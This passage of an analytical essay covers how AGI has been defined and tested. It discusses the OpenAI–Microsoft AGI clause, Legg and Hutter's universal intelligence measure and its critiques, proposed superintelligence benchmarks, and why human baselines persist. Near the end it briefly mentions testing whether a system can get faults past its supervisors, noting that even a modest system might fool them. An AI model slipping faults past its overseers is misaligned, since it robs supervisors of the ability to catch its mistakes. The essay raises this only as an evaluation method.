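Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. His remark is hard to classify because it may not have been about a test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads it as a claim about history, that people may one day look back on Astra as the beginning of an era. No current benchmark could refute that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, he and his chief scientist plan to define what that means when the time comes.

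A fair way to judge these accusations is to ask whether someone wrote down a criterion, saw a system meet it and then replaced it with a harder one. On the public record, neither Marcus nor ARC Prize has clearly done this. If more people published their criteria in advance, as Forrester, Marcus and Brundage did, such accusations would be easier to check.

### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later explained that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system.

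This gave the decision to a party with an interest in the result, since OpenAI could keep its most valuable technology from its largest investor by declaring AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The charter would not have helped settle a dispute, because lawyers would have had to argue about what "most economically valuable work" meant.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tried a financial test instead. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a report that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they measure something else. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without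 being intelligent, and a general system might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The announcement didn't state which test the panel would use. In February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged, again without giving the definition. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms with fixed dates.

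| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
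| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud | Until AGI | Ended |

The October terms had already made less depend on AGI, since Microsoft would keep its licence for models and products whether or not AGI was declared. But a declaration could still have ended OpenAI's payments. Under the April terms, the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was officially announcing AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for OpenAI's mission and spirit.

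Like everyone else, the panel would have had no agreed standard for AGI. Its members could have judged Astra by the charter, a psychological profile or a test of learning, and might well have reached different verdicts depending on which they used. A fixed date, the end of 2030, avoids this problem because the two companies don't have to agree on whether a system is AGI.

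## Can general intelligence be defined without comparing machines to people?

Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a formula that contains no human scores.

### A sum over all environments

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" starts from the informal idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In one of the paper's examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased,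 a good agent notices and changes its guess.

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and it is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, when an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58.

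A toy version has three environments and two agents. One agent, the learner, keeps a record of its recent actions and the rewards that followed. The other, a chess program, plays chess perfectly and presses buttons at random everywhere else. The program lengths are invented, and a real description of chess would be much longer.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
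|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Switching buttons pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.325, and the chess program scores about 0.188. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank on their scale of universal intelligence. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, so they think some learning programs might not be far behind people. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, is at the top of the scale. It considers every possible environment, gives more weight to simple ones that fit what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

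### Can anyone calculate the score?

No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. They can't check for every regularity, so they check for many. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Developers can similarly train for a fixed benchmark, which is a good reason to want a definition that goes beyond any one test, even though researchers still need a test.

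Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test by generating short programs at random and using each as an environment. Each extra bit makes a program half as likely to be generated, so shorter programs count for more in the agent's average reward without any separate weighting. They discarded programs that took too long and ran the others twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. Human-normalised Atari scores also put random play at zero, but they use a person's score as the 100% mark, whereas this test needs no human score.

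Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, gave a related test to people and to a simple learning program, partly to see whether the gap between their scores matched the expected gap in intelligence. The test's definition didn't mention people, but checking whether the test worked relied on their scores.

*Universal Intelligence* has another weakness as a measure of advanced systems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need descriptions of more than 100 bits, but the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. In the toy example, perfect play at chess adds less than 0.001 to the score. Simple environments can still be very hard, since a few lines of code can multiply two huge prime numbers and reward the agent for finding them. But performance in work such as medicine, which needs a long description,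 would hardly affect the score.

### Which programming language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the language. Suppose a different language has a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 1 bit and the two button games take 5 and 6. The learner's score falls to 0.091 and the chess program's rises to 0.523, although neither agent has changed.

Switching programming languages lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that lets the new language run programs written in the old one. This limit still allows large changes in an environment's weight. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, the weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

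Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines. If the language is unrestricted, however, the choice can largely determine the score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take an AIXI built around one language and construct an environment where its first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. Another language can give this environment 99% of the total weight. Measured in that language, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that any computer program, even one that does nothing, can come as close as you like to the top score in some language.

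The languages in such proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call two of their own constructions unnatural. But there is no agreed definition of what makes a language natural. One attempt compared languages by how easily they simulate each other and found that no stable ranking exists. Requiring a language to have a short interpreter in some trusted language doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the trusted language.

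Another reply is that experience makes the choice of language unimportant, which holds for prediction but not for agents in general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the language's influence on predictions fades as data accumulate. A forecaster sees what happens whatever the forecast was, but an agent that expects disaster from pressing a button never presses it, so it never learns that the button was safe. Leike and Hutter prove that a badly chosen language can trap AIXI in almost any routine this way, provided the routine keeps earning some reward.

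Legg and Veness discuss an earlier suggestion by Legg and Hutter to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. This would help AIXI avoid the fatal first action, but the language would still determine the environments used for both practice and the test. Legg and Veness also consider a language modelled on the real world, which would weight each challenge by how often it comes up. That would make the test more useful, but an accountant and a fish meet very different challenges in the same world, so someone would have to decide whose challenges to count.

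### Speed of adaptation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop aiming for generality. They argue that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objects that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention. Their answer is more relevant to measurement, since every test has limits too.

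Their alternative is a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They expect such systems to specialise, because a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's measure, but they object to using people as the yardstick.

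Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as unachievable, because no system with finite resources can do well in all computable environments. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter had answered this in 2007, noting that their formula doesn't weight all environments equally. The formula also has no pass mark, so a system that does badly in most environments gets a lower score. And it already rewards fast learning, since the agent has to work out which environment it is in.

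The new definition still depends on people. A tester needs a human baseline to show that a system exceeds humans at a task, and someone also has to decide which tasks beyond human ability are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards, but they leave the choice to others and consider it largely separate from their argument.

The choice of how to value tasks can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A learns to design malaria drugs in 5 days and to write effective advertisements in 50, while system B needs 50 days for the drugs and 5 for the advertisements. B might rank higher if tasks are valued by what customers would pay, because many people with malaria have little money, but a public vote might favour A.

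It is also unclear how to measure learning speed, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't propose a test. Any measurement would depend on how well a system has to do before it counts as having learned the task.

| System | Time to reach 90% accuracy | Time to reach 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| B | 10 hours | 20 hours |

System A could learn a task ten times as fast as system B if the target is 90% accuracy, but take five times as long as B if the target is 95%. A tester could set the target at the accuracy a particular user needs or at the human level, though using the human level brings back the comparison with people. If a system never reaches the target, its learning time is infinite, and the tester has to choose a cap before calculating an average.

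The tester also has to choose whether to count moves, cost or something else, because a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Astra, for example, learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in few moves but at a high cost. The tester must also make sure the task is new to the system. ARC-AGI-3's designers settled both issues for their own test, but this definition leaves them open.

### General at which tasks?

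Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing, time and other resources the system may use. A system is then AGI if it satisfies nine conditions, including learning from earlier tasks, coping with small changes to a task, and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The breadth condition requires the system to reach a set level of performance on a large enough share of tasks drawn at random from the chosen distribution.

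The main theorem states that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, Majumdar takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and puts each in a distribution of its own. The result is plainly right for the breadth condition, but it is no more surprising than a student passing an algebra exam and failing a history exam. It doesn't show that two reasonable distributions would lead to different verdicts on a real system. It also reveals a weakness in the definition, since a chess program meets the condition for "breadth" if chess is the only task in the distribution.

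Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. But the theorem guarantees this only when the change is larger than the permitted failure rate, and a system that passes comfortably can still pass after a small change. Suppose the standard allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 3%. If a task it always fails replaces 2% of the distribution, its failure rate rises to 0.98 × 3% + 2%, or about 4.9%, and it still passes. If that task replaces 3%, the failure rate is 5.9% and the system no longer passes.

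Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no program can read the code of any given system and always decide correctly whether the system is AGI. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem, which rules out such a program for any nontrivial property of what programs do. But Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, while this definition limits a system's resources. If there are finitely many tasks and each attempt has a time limit, a tester can in principle run the system on all of them.

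Testers rarely need certainty. A system that fails more than 3% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 100 randomly drawn tasks, so passing them all is good evidence that a system fails no more than 3% of tasks.

Anyone who claims generality still has to say which tasks they mean and how much each one counts. Universal intelligence does both, since its weights amount to a distribution over environments. The choice of programming language determines that distribution, so Leike and Hutter had already shown how much depends on it. A definition that requires success on every task in a fixed list needs no distribution, but someone has to choose the tasks. Even scales that rate a task's demands before any system attempts it rely on people to choose which demands to rate.

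### Superintelligence and large organisations

Legg and Hutter later returned to human comparisons themselves in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-authored about what might follow AGI. The report uses universal intelligence to describe a continuum with AIXI at the top, but it marks the levels below AIXI by comparison with people. AGI matches the median person on most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about.

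One proposal compares an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date matters because better tools make people more capable. If the experts could use any technology, they could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem, so no machine could beat them.

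Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system an artificial superintelligence when adding a large group of people no longer improves its results. They decide against this definition partly because it is harder to meet, since people may become much more capable with AI's help. In one respect it would be easier to test, because testers could run the system with and without people, as in the centaur evaluations that Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose.

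Nobody could carry out the comparison with 2010 literally. Paying 20,000 experts $100,000 a year for ten years would cost $20 billion for one problem. The experts also couldn't forget what they had learned since 2010. The standard is the best that a well-coordinated group could hypothetically do, so beating a real organisation wouldn't be enough.

A smaller test could compare an AI system with organisations on a single task. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Testers could hire several software companies to do the same job, since companies differ in ability just as people do. The companies and the AI system would need the same instructions, budget and acceptance tests, and the testers would have to decide which AI tools the companies could use. They would also have to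 monitor the finished programs for months, because some faults appear only in use. The test would still cover only one kind of work, whereas the definition requires virtually all kinds.

Evidence from past results is easier to get. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI-built proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, which mathematicians had not managed to prove themselves. But nobody had put 20,000 coordinated people on the problem, and a single success is weak evidence of how a system would do on other tasks.

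An organisation is much harder to beat than one person, but it is still a human baseline. Someone has to specify which people it consists of, what tools they have and how they combine their work. Once two systems beat the organisation, the comparison can't show which of them is better. A measure of universal intelligence would rank them in principle, but nobody can calculate it.

### Why keep a human reference?

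The best reason to keep comparing machines with people is that decisions about AI concern people. An employer has to choose between a system and the staff who would otherwise do the work. Supervisors' ability to catch a dangerous system's mistakes depends on how its abilities compare with theirs. Courts often judge a doctor by what a competent doctor would have done, and they may want a similar standard for medical software. A universal intelligence score of 0.325 wouldn't help in these cases because it doesn't show how the system compares with people.

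But a general human level wouldn't help much either, because each decision depends on particular effects. The employer needs to know how costs and error counts change when the system does the company's own work. A laboratory can test supervision by having the system try to get faults past its supervisors and counting how many they catch. A court needs to know whether the software caused an injury that a competent doctor would have prevented. A system below the median person on most abilities could still fool its supervisors, and one far above the median could get the company's invoices wrong.

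This reply is convincing when people know which effect to look for and have time to measure it. Researchers in the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening could count missed cancers because doctors already knew these mattered. A labour ministry that wants to know which occupations a new model will affect can't run a trial in every one. It could use a comparison with people across many separate abilities to decide where to look first. A single verdict on whether the model is at human level would be much less useful.
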